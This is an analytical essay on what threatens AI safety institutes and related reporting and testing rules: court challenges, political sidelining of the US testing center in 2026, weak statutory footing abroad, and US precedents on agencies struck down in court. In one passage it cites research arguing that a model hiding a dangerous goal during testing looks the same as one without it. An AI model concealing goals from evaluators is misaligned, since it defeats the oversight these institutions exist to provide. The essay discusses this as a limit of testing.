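# Legal fragility and technical failure as risks to AI safety institutions

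## What does it mean for a safety institution to fail legally rather than technically?

An AI safety institution is a public body or legal duty through which a government tries to find out how dangerous an advanced AI model is. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes in November 2023, and five other jurisdictions had followed by the time the Washington think tank IAPS published its survey, *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*. Over roughly the same period, a US executive order and the European Union's AI Act attached legal duties to the largest AI training runs. Only the EU Act is still in force. Courts can strike such arrangements down, politicians can abandon them, and their tests can fail to work.

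Three kinds of institution matter here. An AI safety institute studies and tests advanced models, usually without power to compel developers. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) recounts that the UK's institute tested Anthropic's Mythos model and found that the model could carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take people 20 hours. A reporting rule requires developers to tell a government about large training runs, computing clusters or test results. Under the EU Act, for example, a company must notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model passes a set amount of training computation. An evaluation mandate requires developers to test a model, or to let others test it, before or after release. The EU Act imposes one on the developers of those same large models.

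Unlike the other two, the institutes have nothing to enforce, so a developer who turns one away breaks no law. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a 2026 article on the testing body in the US Commerce Department (the US center), reports that neither federal officials nor AI companies are legally required to listen to the center. The UK institute has no regulatory powers either, but it has almost six times the US center's funding and more than three times its staff, and it appears to have more influence inside its government.

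### Why the law counts FLOP

Reporting rules and evaluation mandates need a trigger that identifies the few models, among thousands, that a government worries about. Lawmakers in Washington and Brussels both chose training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single calculation, such as an addition or multiplication, on two numbers stored in the format computers use for decimals. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second.

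*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. By the same arithmetic, a developer would need about 530,000 of these chips for a week, or some 10,000 for a year, to reach the 2023 US order's threshold of 10^26 operations. In practice it would need more, since chips do not run at full speed throughout. The EU threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25. Training compute was growing about fourfold a year when the paper was written, so the gap between the two thresholds amounted to some 20 months of growth.

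Heim and Koessler favor a compute threshold partly because models trained with more compute tend to perform better, but mostly because it is convenient. A developer can estimate compute cheaply before training starts, and the burden falls on companies that can afford enormous computing bills. Direct measures of capability or risk would be better proxies for danger, but nobody can take them until the model exists. Heim and Koessler therefore want the threshold to act as a first filter that brings a model to the regulator's attention, and they oppose using it alone to decide what safeguards a developer must adopt.

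One claimed advantage, that outsiders such as cloud providers can verify a developer's compute figure, is still largely unrealized. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), no existing regime has independent technical means to check whether a developer reported its compute accurately, or reported a run at all.

### The ladder of legal authority

How easily a government can lose one of these institutions depends a good deal on the kind of legal instrument that created it. These instruments form a hierarchy, and the lower ones usually get their legal force from those above.

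| Rung | Example | Who can undo it | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitution or treaty | The EU's founding treaties; the Council of Europe's AI convention | For the US Constitution, two-thirds of each house of Congress plus three-quarters of the states; for the EU treaties, every member state. A single country can leave a treaty | Years to amend; often months to leave |
| Statute | The EU AI Act; California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI developers | The legislature, or a court that finds it unconstitutional or in conflict with higher law | Months to years |
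| Regulation | A rule in which an agency sets reporting forms and deadlines | The agency, by making a new rule; the legislature; a court | Usually months or more |
| Executive order | The 2023 US order on AI | The sitting president; Congress, where it delegated the power; a court | The same day |
| Voluntary agreement | The US center's testing agreements with developers | Either side | Usually at once or on short notice |

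The EU AI Act is formally a "regulation", but it ranks with statutes because the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopted it as legislation.

To repeal a US regulation, an agency must generally publish a proposal, take public comments and answer the significant ones, and the repeal normally takes effect no sooner than 30 days after publication. According to Bowers and Sheffner (2021), *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules*, courts review a repeal as closely as they review a new rule: the agency has to explain its change of mind, give good reasons and consider people who had relied on the old policy. But an agency can skip the comment stage for "good cause", and it can usually withdraw a finished rule without any of these steps if the Federal Register, the government's official journal, has not yet published it. So a rule that an outgoing administration completes in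 its last weeks may have almost no protection.

An executive order has none of these defences. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021) explains that a president can generally revoke any predecessor's order. In February 1993, Bill Clinton revoked a requirement that federal contractors post notices about workers' rights over union dues. George W. Bush restored it in February 2001, and Barack Obama revoked it again in January 2009. An order is also binding only if it rests on the president's constitutional powers or on authority that Congress has delegated.

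Statutes offer a firmer legal footing, but Liu (2026), in *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, observes that they are hard to change once in place and that AI can make a bill outdated before it leaves committee. This matters for compute thresholds in particular. LawAI, a legal research institute, warned in April 2025 that without regular updating an AI law may soon stop covering the systems its drafters had in mind, and that we should expect this by default.

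### Five grounds of attack in court

Opponents can legally challenge how a body or rule is structured, whether it has the power it claims, whether it followed the required procedure, whether it violates rights, and whether the level of government that created it may act at all.

A legal challenge to an institution's structure concerns its creation, funding and leadership. In National Review's *How the Biden-Harris Administration Created an Unlawful AI Regulatory Agency* (2024), Paul Winfree, a former White House budget official, argued that Congress had never authorized the US institute or appropriated money for it, and that officials had diverted funds meant for other programs. The article is an opinion piece, and no court judgment backs it. Such a lawsuit would also need a plaintiff whom the institute had harmed, and a body that tests models only by consent harms few potential plaintiffs.

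A safety institution may be lawfully established and still claim a power it lacks. Ball and Frazier examine this problem in a plan, under discussion in the White House in spring 2026, for the government to vet new models before release. Among the statutes a president might invoke, they find none that clearly permits compulsory vetting. The most likely candidate, the Defense Production Act of 1950, lets officials gather information from industry, but they read that power as limited to helping administer the Act, so it would not let officials make a company hand over a model. The Supreme Court's major questions doctrine adds a further obstacle, because it requires an agency to have clear authorization from Congress for powers of great economic or political significance. Courts have also abandoned Chevron deference, the practice of accepting agencies' reasonable readings of ambiguous statutes.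 LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* treats both developments as obstacles to updating regulatory definitions quickly.

Procedural failures are the easiest legal failures to recover from, because the agency can often repair the fault. If it lowered a compute threshold overnight without taking comments, a court could throw out the change, and the agency could redo it properly but would lose time. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think that ordinary rulemaking may be too slow for AI even when an agency makes no mistakes. Yet the same procedural requirements also protect a safety rule from an administration that wants to remove it.

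Violations of rights are much harder to repair, since Congress cannot cure a constitutional defect by passing a clearer law. In the United States the main worry is the First Amendment. A duty to publish safety information may be compelled speech, which is speech the government orders someone to make. A ban on publishing may be a prior restraint, which blocks speech before it happens. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat a scheme for classifying AI research as the most suspect kind of prior restraint, lawful only against a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. They are more hopeful about licensing the release of models, partly because they think the First Amendment probably does not protect model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. The question is unsettled, and their institutional ties favor restriction, since Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute,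 which has long warned of catastrophe from advanced AI.

The last ground concerns which level of government may act. In the United States, federal law can displace state law (preemption). Even without a federal statute, the dormant Commerce Clause, a limit that courts infer from the Constitution, bars states from discriminating against interstate trade or burdening it unduly. Whether a state law survives can depend heavily on how the laws are worded. Some proposals for federal preemption spare "generally applicable" state laws, but LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* concludes that California's SB 53 would probably not qualify, because it puts new requirements on AI companies specifically.

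The three kinds of institution differ in their legal exposure. An institute that works by consent is open mainly to the challenge that it was not lawfully created or funded. Reporting rules and evaluation mandates are open to all five challenges because they impose requirements on private companies.

### Legal, political and technical failure

Take an invented country with an invented Model Testing Office, which by law must examine every large model before release.

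A legal failure is the loss of an institution, its rules or its powers because a court finds them unlawful or because their statutory basis is missing or has expired. For example, a developer might sue, and the court might find that the statute the Office relies on covers only the safety of industrial machinery. The Office would then have to stop testing AI models, even though the minister responsible wanted it to continue.

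Suppose instead that nobody sues, but a new government lawfully moves the Office's best engineers to other work, cuts its budget by 90% and ignores its reports. This is political failure, which covers repeal, defunding, renaming, sidelining and non-enforcement.

Or suppose the Office keeps its powers, money and staff. It puts a model through hundreds of tests and clears it, and a month later criminals shut down a hospital network using a capability that none of the tests revealed. In a technical failure like this, the institution survives and people use it, but its tests or thresholds miss the danger they were meant to catch. Lawyers have a related idea, the "governance misspecification problem", in which a rule relies on a proxy for what it is meant to address, and the proxy stops working. An article on this problem appears alongside LawAI's *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?*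 A compute threshold is one such proxy. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in one design might take only 10^24 in another that does more of its computing when people use the model, and neither the US nor the EU threshold counts that later computing.

Legal and political failure can be hard to separate in real cases. President Biden's order of October 2023 made developers report training runs above 10^26 operations. No court had struck it down when Donald Trump rescinded it on returning to office in January 2025. A useful test is whether the rule would have ended even if the officials in charge had wanted to keep it. This one would not have ended that January, so the failure was political. But its weak legal footing let Trump end it with one signature. Congress had never passed a statute requiring these reports, and Ball and Frazier think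 the Defense Production Act is unlikely to be a stable basis for such demands. If Congress had put the duty in a statute, Trump would have had to either get Congress to repeal it or leave it on the books and decline to enforce it.

The institute fared differently, since rescinding the order did not undo it, as Meyer (2025) notes in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*. This is hard to reconcile with Winfree's account that the order established the institute. Meyer thought reported layoffs had effectively finished it anyway, but the US center was still testing models in 2026. Transformer describes how the White House removed the center's new head after four days and how the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments, steps that, like the reported layoffs, required no court ruling.

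### The claim and its rivals

The claim examined here is that legal fragility, meaning exposure to legal failure, is the binding risk for AI safety institutions, the one whose removal would most improve an institution's chance of doing its job. The idea resembles the binding constraint in economics, the shortage that limits output even when everything else is plentiful.

Suppose an institution faces a 10% chance of legal failure, a 30% chance of political failure and a 50% chance of technical failure, and that the three are independent. Its chance of doing its job is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5, or about 32%. Removing the legal risk alone raises this to 35%, removing the political risk alone raises it to 45%, and removing the technical risk alone raises it to 63%. When the risks are independent, removing the largest one helps most. This may not hold if one kind of failure makes another more likely.

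The essay *The bottleneck is political will, not research* argues that good safety practices already exist, but governments do not enforce them because the people who matter mostly do not believe in the danger. It also argues that a serious regulatory regime would probably cut most of the risk. Its author runs a think tank that does advocacy and tells readers to discount its argument accordingly. Chatham House, the London policy institute, offers some historical support. In the two cases it compares, experts had long understood the risk, but governments could act only after a visible failure overcame political resistance.

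On the technical side, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that laws now call for evidence that current tests cannot supply. A model that hides a dangerous goal during testing, they reason, leaves the same record as a model that never had one, so behavioral tests cannot show that the goal is absent. They accept that these tests work well for narrower questions, such as whether a model shows a particular capability or bias. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also finds that reliable evaluation is difficult and that some problems may appear only in real use. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which scores countries on six dimensions, finds the most progress in institutions and organization, with testing and verification among the weaker areas. This is roughly the pattern one would expect if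 technical weakness were the limiting factor, though a readiness score does not measure how well an institution would survive a lawsuit.

No author appears to have argued explicitly that legal fragility is the binding risk. Mark and Scher come closest, warning that legal challenges could invalidate AI rules, but they also conclude that careful drafting can avoid this. Others want Congress to write the US center into statute (codification). Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* calls for permanent authorization, and Transformer argues that codification would keep a hostile administration from easily eliminating the center. But codification in this sense is a remedy for political failure. If "legal fragility" included everything a politician can easily repeal, the claim that it is the binding risk would be nearly true by definition. The narrower meaning, in which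 a court or a missing or expired statute causes the failure, is therefore the one worth testing.

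## What legal foundation does each AI safety institute have?

The US center outlived the 2023 executive order because its existence never depended on the order. President Biden directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards laboratory in the Commerce Department, to write guidelines for testing AI, but he did not create an institute. Two days later, Vice President Kamala Harris announced one, and on November 2, 2023 the department published NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), a nonbinding notice inviting outside organizations to work with NIST.

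### The United States: general statutes and a secretary's signature

The center's legal basis is the ordinary law that governs NIST. Future of Life Institute's *National Institute of Standards and Technology* lists the main provisions, which are in Title 15 of the US Code and cover NIST's basic functions, budget authority and work on voluntary product standards. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 added a more specific section, 278h-1, which gives NIST the job of supporting research, best practices and voluntary standards for trustworthy AI (U.S. Code, 2024). NIST's *AI Congressional Mandates, Executive Orders and Actions* also lists the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. These laws authorize the kind of work the center does, but none of them establishes a center for testing advanced models, and they leave the department to decide who does the work.

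The center's legal basis is probably enough to survive a lawsuit, because the center works by consent. In 2024 Winfree objected that Congress had neither authorized the institute nor funded it. The first objection still holds in the sense that no authorizing statute names the center. That would matter more if the center issued orders to developers, because Congress has enacted no broad regulatory authority over AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The second objection is out of date, because Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the center for fiscal year 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Since Congress set aside this money for the center by name, it is hard to argue that officials are running it without Congress's knowledge. But the appropriation guarantees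 no minimum, and Congress has to renew it.

The same arrangement leaves the center easy to change from within. Congress founded NIST by statute in 1901, and only Congress can abolish it. A part of NIST that no statute mentions lacks that protection, because a 1950 reorganization plan gives the Commerce Secretary control over most of the department's functions and freedom to delegate them. Secretary Howard Lutnick used this sort of freedom in June 2025, when he "re-established", in NIST's words, the AI Safety Institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). FedScoop, which covers federal technology, judged the center's main role to be largely unchanged, though its name no longer included "safety".

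In autumn 2026, President Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", as Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) reported. By October the center had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Neither renaming needed a vote in Congress or public comment.

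NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the center's present mission as being industry's main point of contact in the government for testing. The center signs voluntary agreements with developers, helps write voluntary standards, and leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign adversaries' models and is supposed to represent the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments. Without a developer's cooperation, it can test only those advanced models whose weights anyone can download, and many of the strongest of these are Chinese.

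The US institute has a modest 2026 budget of about $15 million, according to Transformer. Two-thirds of that is the $10 million appropriation. The rest comes from a two-year, $10 million loan, half of which counts toward 2026, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to federal agencies' computer systems. The staff is also small, but Transformer rates it among the strongest technical teams in Washington and notes that its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who once led work on model alignment at OpenAI.

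### How the US center lost ground in 2026

In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became head of the center. Transformer links the removal partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. Chris Fall replaced him the same month. In May the Commerce Department deleted a section of its website that described the center's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, and gave no explanation.

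On June 2 Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. It told the Treasury Secretary, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency to build a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of advanced models. The director of the NSA would decide when developers and researchers could see the results. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that later that month officials told the center to pause its public reports on models while the government put the order into effect. Within weeks Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in a letter to two White House officials, asking them to let the center publish "to the extent possible" and work alongside the NSA (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research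 on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

The Associated Press was overstating the case by November when it reported, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), that the center had stopped publishing its research. On July 17 NIST (2026) released the center's assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. That month the center and its British counterpart also published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI. NIST also lists an assessment of GLM-5.3, a model Z.ai released in August, and draft guidance on measuring how much AI adds to what people could do without it, which is open for comment until February 2027.

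A narrower but probably more important part of the work dropped out. The model assessments that NIST lists from after June all concern Chinese systems, and the center seems to have cut back even on those. In an August 13 letter to Lutnick, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, complained that the latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer included findings on propaganda and censorship, both of which Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan had directed the center to study.

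Fall resigned on July 20, after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment had always been temporary, but Khanna's letter cites public reports that the White House ousted Fall as well as Burns. No public evidence settles whether the department's account or the one cited by Khanna, an opposition politician, is right. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, who had taken office only on June 30, became acting head. The department expected to name a permanent head within weeks but still had not done so in November.

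Control meanwhile moved toward the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) summarized a report in The Information on October 12. According to that report, Lutnick had invited Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to help manage the center around April. The administration now planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to both men. On November 8 the AP reported that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both stories rely on unnamed sources, but they are consistent with each other.

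Critics of the move told the AP they worry that politicians will mute the center's findings to please the industry. Others told the AP that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The second view has some merit. When the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models earlier in the year, the center seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but Transformer found that the results had little influence. People close to the president had the influence. A center that reports to the White House might at least be present when such decisions are made, though it would have less freedom to say something unwelcome.

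### What a codifying statute would have prevented

A statute would have prevented fewer of these events than its supporters tend to suggest. The right comparison is with an ordinary statute, such as the one proposed in the bill to codify the center that the House Science Committee unanimously approved in June 2026.

A statute naming the U.S. institute would have prevented the renamings, since only Congress can change a name it has enacted. It would also prevent anyone from quietly abolishing the institute, which nobody has tried.

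Burns's removal would have been harder to prevent by statute. Whoever appoints an official can normally dismiss them unless Congress says otherwise, so a statute that only created the post of director would not have protected Burns. Congress would also have had to limit the grounds for dismissal, and the Supreme Court has become steadily less willing to uphold such limits. No statute could have kept Fall from resigning, and although one could set a deadline for naming a successor, governments often miss such deadlines.

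Deleting the web page on testing agreements would also have been lawful under a statute that merely codified the center, unless the statute required the center to publish its agreements. Careful drafting could have made the most difference to the pause on model reports, because a duty to publish assessments would have made a blanket pause unlawful. But Congress would almost certainly exempt classified material, and the June order moved the cyber testing into a classified process. The duty might also be hard to enforce in court, because a researcher who wanted to read a report may not have suffered the kind of injury that lets a person sue. Congressional hearings and the budget would then be the main ways to enforce it.

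A statute that placed the center inside NIST, under NIST's director, would block a formal transfer to the White House. It would not stop the Commerce Secretary from asking two presidential advisers to help run the center, or stop staff from taking informal instructions. Federal law already allows departments to lend employees to the White House. The draft by the House Science Committee (2026) also doesn't settle where the center belongs, since it lets the Secretary study moving it elsewhere in the Commerce Department or making it an agency there.

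So a statute that only codified the center would not clearly have prevented any of the five events of 2026, though one with a strong publication duty might have prevented two. Transformer argues that codification would insulate the center from political influence. It would protect the center from closure, but officials sidelined the center without closing it, and they would have kept most of the means to do so even with a statute.

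### The United Kingdom: safe from the courts, open to ministers

The UK's AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and grew out of a taskforce that ministers set up in 2023. It has no statute of its own and no separate legal personality, so its staff are civil servants who act in the name of the Secretary of State. The government did not need Parliament's permission to create it, because British ministers can organize their departments, hire people and sign agreements without a specific Act, as long as Parliament votes the money and they do not override anyone's legal rights.

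If Parliament did pass an Act for the institute, no court could strike it down. The UK has no single constitutional document that ranks above ordinary statutes, and under the doctrine of parliamentary sovereignty, an Act of Parliament is the highest form of domestic law. Judges can declare that an Act is incompatible with the Human Rights Act 1998, but the Act stays in force unless Parliament or ministers change it. Before Brexit, judges could also set aside Acts that conflicted with EU law, and they retain only a narrow part of that power. In a 2005 case about the ban on hunting with dogs, some senior judges suggested that courts might refuse to obey Parliament in extreme cases, but no court has ever done so on that ground.

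An AI company therefore could not have a British testing law annulled by arguing, as it might in the United States, that the legislature had delegated too much power or compelled speech. It could, however, challenge the regulations and decisions that ministers make under an Act. The Supreme Court quashed the government's fees for employment tribunals in 2017 because the statute behind them did not allow ministers to obstruct access to justice. A compute threshold set by regulation could be challenged in the same way, although Parliament could restore it with a new Act.

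None of this protects the institute now, because there is no Act. The minister who runs it can also merge, shrink or close it. A court could review a closure, but it would ask only whether the minister had followed a lawful and rational process, including any consultation the government had promised. If not, the minister would usually have to decide again.

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation is a British precedent in the same department's field. The government founded it in 2018 to advise on AI and data, and said it intended to put the centre on a statutory footing, but never did. Ministers therefore did not have to repeal any law when they disbanded its advisory board in 2023 and turned what remained into a unit with a different name in early 2024.

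For now, the British institute's usefulness protects it. Transformer reports that its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and that a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, became its interim director in September 2025. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found, and none from the American center. A new minister would hesitate to give up an institute with this record. But influence that depends on a few people and on a prime minister's interest can end when they leave.

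Published comparisons of the British and American budgets agree fairly well about Britain and differ mainly over whether to count the American loan. The AP puts the American center's budget at $10 million, about one-eighth of the British budget, which implies roughly $80 million for Britain. Transformer puts the center's budget at $15 million and the British budget at "almost six times" that, which implies a little under $90 million.

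The Labour government has planned a bill to give the institute a legal footing, but had not introduced it by the end of 2025. In the King's Speech of July 2024, the government promised to seek legislation on developers of the most powerful models. That November, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the bill would make the voluntary testing agreements binding and turn the institute into a body at arm's length from ministers. The government then postponed it repeatedly. A separate bill from Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, proposes a new AI Authority, but bills from individual members seldom pass without government support.

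### Japan, South Korea, Canada and Singapore

Japan launched its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the economy ministry. The agency has a statutory basis, but the institute has none of its own and works through voluntary guidance and evaluation methods. An AI promotion law passed in May 2025 lets the government investigate harmful uses and advise companies, but it carries no penalties and left the institute's position largely unchanged. Japan's Supreme Court can strike down statutes but has done so only about a dozen times since 1947, and it would have little reason to object to an institute whose guidance is voluntary.

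South Korea went further and gave its institute a basis in statute. The institute opened in November 2024 within the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a government-funded laboratory, and the AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. The Act permits but does not require the science minister to operate an AI safety institute, so a minister who stopped doing so would be hard to take to court. The Act's legal duties fall on companies, and the ministry enforces them. They include safety obligations for models above a compute threshold, which the government has set by decree at 10^26 FLOP. Fines are capped at 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose any for at least the first year. The Constitutional Court could annul provisions of the Act, but a company would have far more reason to challenge the duties than the article on the institute,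 and the institute would continue if the court struck down only the duties.

Canada's institute, launched in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, sits within the federal industry department and has no statute either. A government bill that would have regulated high-impact AI systems died when Parliament's session ended in January 2025. The institute lost a law it might have worked with, but was not otherwise affected. Singapore gave the role to a Nanyang Technological University research center that had started in 2022 with S$50 million of public money. The government could end that arrangement by withdrawing the designation or the funding.

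Of the six, only South Korea has a statute that provides for its institute, but a minister still decides whether to run it. By contrast, the EU's AI Office enforces the AI Act and has powers that developers can challenge in court. The budget figures below are not strictly comparable because Canada's covers five years and Singapore's covers the host center.

| Institute | What created it | Own statute | Who can close it | What it can compel | Money and staff |
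|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (CAISSI) | Commerce Department decision, November 2023, under NIST's general statutes | No; a House committee approved a bill in June 2026 | The Commerce Secretary, or Congress | Nothing | About $15 million in 2026, a third of it borrowed; under a third of the UK's staff |
| United Kingdom (AI Security Institute) | Ministerial decision, November 2023 | No; bill promised in 2024 | The Secretary of State | Nothing | Roughly $80–90 million a year; more than three times the US staff |
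| Japan | Government decision, February 2024, inside a statutory agency | No | The government | Nothing | A few dozen staff |
| South Korea | Government decision, November 2024, inside a public laboratory | Yes, since January 2026, but permissive | The science minister, in practice | Nothing itself; the ministry enforces the AI Basic Act | About 30 staff planned at launch |
| Canada | Government decision, November 2024 | No | The government | Nothing | C$50 million over five years |
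| Singapore | Government designation of a university center, 2024 | No | The government | Nothing | S$50 million for the host center from 2022 |

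## What happened to earlier agencies that were struck down in court?

No court appears to have ruled yet on whether a government may set up an AI safety institute or impose a national duty to report large training runs. The closest evidence comes from older US agencies, which opponents have challenged in the Supreme Court for most of a century. The fifteen cases below are famous, so they are a better guide to how judges handle a legally defective agency than to how often agencies lose.

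Some challengers argued that Congress had set up the agency improperly, for example by letting the wrong people appoint its members, while others objected only to a power the agency claimed.

### The agency that never came back

The National Recovery Administration, which President Franklin Roosevelt set up in 1933, oversaw "codes of fair competition" for whole industries. Trade associations drafted the codes, which covered wages, hours and business practices, and the president could approve them, amend them or write others. Breaking a code was a crime. Prosecutors charged a New York poultry business with violations that included ignoring the wage and hour rules, letting customers pick out individual chickens and selling an unfit chicken.

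In *A. L. A. Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States* (1935), the U.S. Supreme Court ended the prosecution and the codes. The justices held that Congress may let others settle details but must set the policy and standards itself, and that this Act left the president's discretion "virtually unfettered". They also held that slaughtering and selling chickens within New York was local trade, which only the state could regulate.

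The Act was due to expire within three weeks anyway. Congress kept a reduced version of the agency running without the codes until Roosevelt closed it at the start of 1936. By 1940 Congress had restored much of the agency's labor work through detailed statutes, including a 1938 law on minimum wages and maximum hours. The ruling ended the agency, but Congress could have passed a new code system with proper standards and chose not to.

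Courts have rarely struck down laws for vague delegation since the 1930s. Wilson (2022), in *Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States*, counts only three Supreme Court cases that voided vague delegations of power to executive agencies, all from 1935 and 1936. Congress would have to draft an AI law very loosely for courts to strike it down on this ground. A law that made developers' own safety codes binding, with no standards from Congress, would be most at risk.

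### Two bodies that Congress had to rebuild

Congress created the Federal Election Commission in 1974 to enforce limits on campaign money. Leaders of the House and Senate picked four of its six voting members, and the president picked the other two. In Buckley v. Valeo (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court held that people who enforce federal law, write rules or bring lawsuits for the government are "Officers of the United States", and that the Constitution does not let congressional leaders appoint them.

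The remedy was mild. The Court treated the commission's past actions as valid and delayed the loss of its enforcement powers to give Congress time to act. It also let the commission, as it stood, keep its powers to investigate and publish information, because Congress could have given those to one of its own committees. A body that mostly tests models and reports its findings would be doing roughly this kind of work.

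Congress narrowly missed the deadline. According to the Federal Election Commission's *FEC historical timeline*, the commission's executive powers lapsed on March 22, 1976, and returned on May 21, when President Gerald Ford swore in commissioners under a new appointment system. The lapse fell in the middle of the presidential primaries. Five of the six original commissioners came back, and the commission's first full set of regulations took effect in April 1977. The commission had all its powers five years after the ruling.

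Bankruptcy courts fared worse. A 1978 statute gave bankruptcy judges, who served 14-year terms, the power to decide almost any lawsuit related to a bankruptcy. The Constitution reserves the federal judicial power for judges with life tenure and salaries that Congress cannot cut. The Federal Judicial Center's *Northern Pipeline Construction Co. v. Marathon Pipe Line Co* (2020) recounts that Congress knew of the problem. In 1977 the House Judiciary Committee had warned that judges without life tenure most likely could not exercise such powers. The Justice Department opposed creating a second set of tenured judges, partly because doing so would lower the prestige of the existing judges, and Congress chose the department's approach.

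Northern Pipeline, a bankrupt construction company, then sued Marathon in bankruptcy court for breach of contract, and Marathon argued that the court had no right to hear the case. In June 1982 six Supreme Court justices agreed. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Utah later explained that they struck down the whole grant of jurisdiction to bankruptcy judges because they could not separate the lawful part from the unlawful part. The justices postponed the effect of their ruling until October, and then until December 24, to give Congress time to pass a new law.

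Congress missed both deadlines. For about eighteen months the courts operated under emergency rules that the judges' own governing body had proposed. Critics called the rules unworkable and possibly unlawful. In 1984 Congress made bankruptcy judges officers of the ordinary federal trial courts, who could issue final rulings only in certain kinds of case. That arrangement was still working five years after the original ruling, although the Supreme Court struck down part of it in 2011.

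### Cutting out the defect

Severance means that a court removes an unlawful provision and leaves the rest of the law or agency in place. A judge asks whether the remaining provisions can work on their own, and whether Congress would have wanted them without the unlawful one. Since 2010 the Supreme Court has used severance to deal with most defects in how Congress structured an agency.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the firms that audit listed companies. Congress created it in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) appoints its five members. The SEC could dismiss them only for serious misconduct or failure, and the Supreme Court assumed that the president could dismiss SEC commissioners only for cause too. In 2010 the Court held, in Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board,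 that these two layers of protection against dismissal put the board too far from the president's control.

The Court then removed the inner layer and left the rest of the law in place. It did so even though Congress had not written a severability clause, which tells courts to keep the rest of a law if one part fails, according to the ABA Journal's *Supreme Court ‘Reinvigorates’ Separation of Powers with Ruling on SOX Board Removals*. Bader complained in *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* that the Court had refused to invalidate much of a law whose central provisions were unconstitutional. Bader is a lawyer at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns against regulation, but the complaint fairly reflects how little the challengers gained. Five years later the board was still inspecting auditors under the same statute.

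Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (2020) is a closer parallel to AI reporting rules because it began with a demand for information. The bureau protects consumers of financial products such as loans. Congress gave it a single director with a five-year term, whom the president could remove only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office" (Congressional Research Service, 2020). In 2017 the bureau ordered Seila Law, a California law firm, to hand over documents for an investigation into telemarketing. The firm argued that the order was invalid because of the limits on removing the director.

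Five justices agreed that the protection was unconstitutional. Seven agreed that the Court could remove it and keep the bureau, partly because the statute had a severability clause. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that Congress would rather the Court used "a scalpel rather than a bulldozer". Although the firm had won its constitutional argument, an appeals court later that year ordered it to comply with the bureau's original demand, because a director whom the president could dismiss had since approved it.

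Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch would instead have refused to enforce the demand and left Congress to repair the statute. That remedy would do far more damage than severance to a body whose main job is to collect information, because any company that received a demand could presumably refuse it until Congress acted.

Severance usually takes away the agency's independence. The SEC dismissed the audit board's chair in 2021 without having to prove misconduct. The consumer bureau's director resigned at President Biden's request in January 2021, and President Trump dismissed the next one in February 2025. By June 2025, five years after Seila Law, the bureau still had its legal powers, but its new leaders had told staff to stop work and were trying to dismiss most of them. The ruling made these changes easier by removing the director's protection from dismissal, though it did not cause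 them.

### The end of protected commissioners

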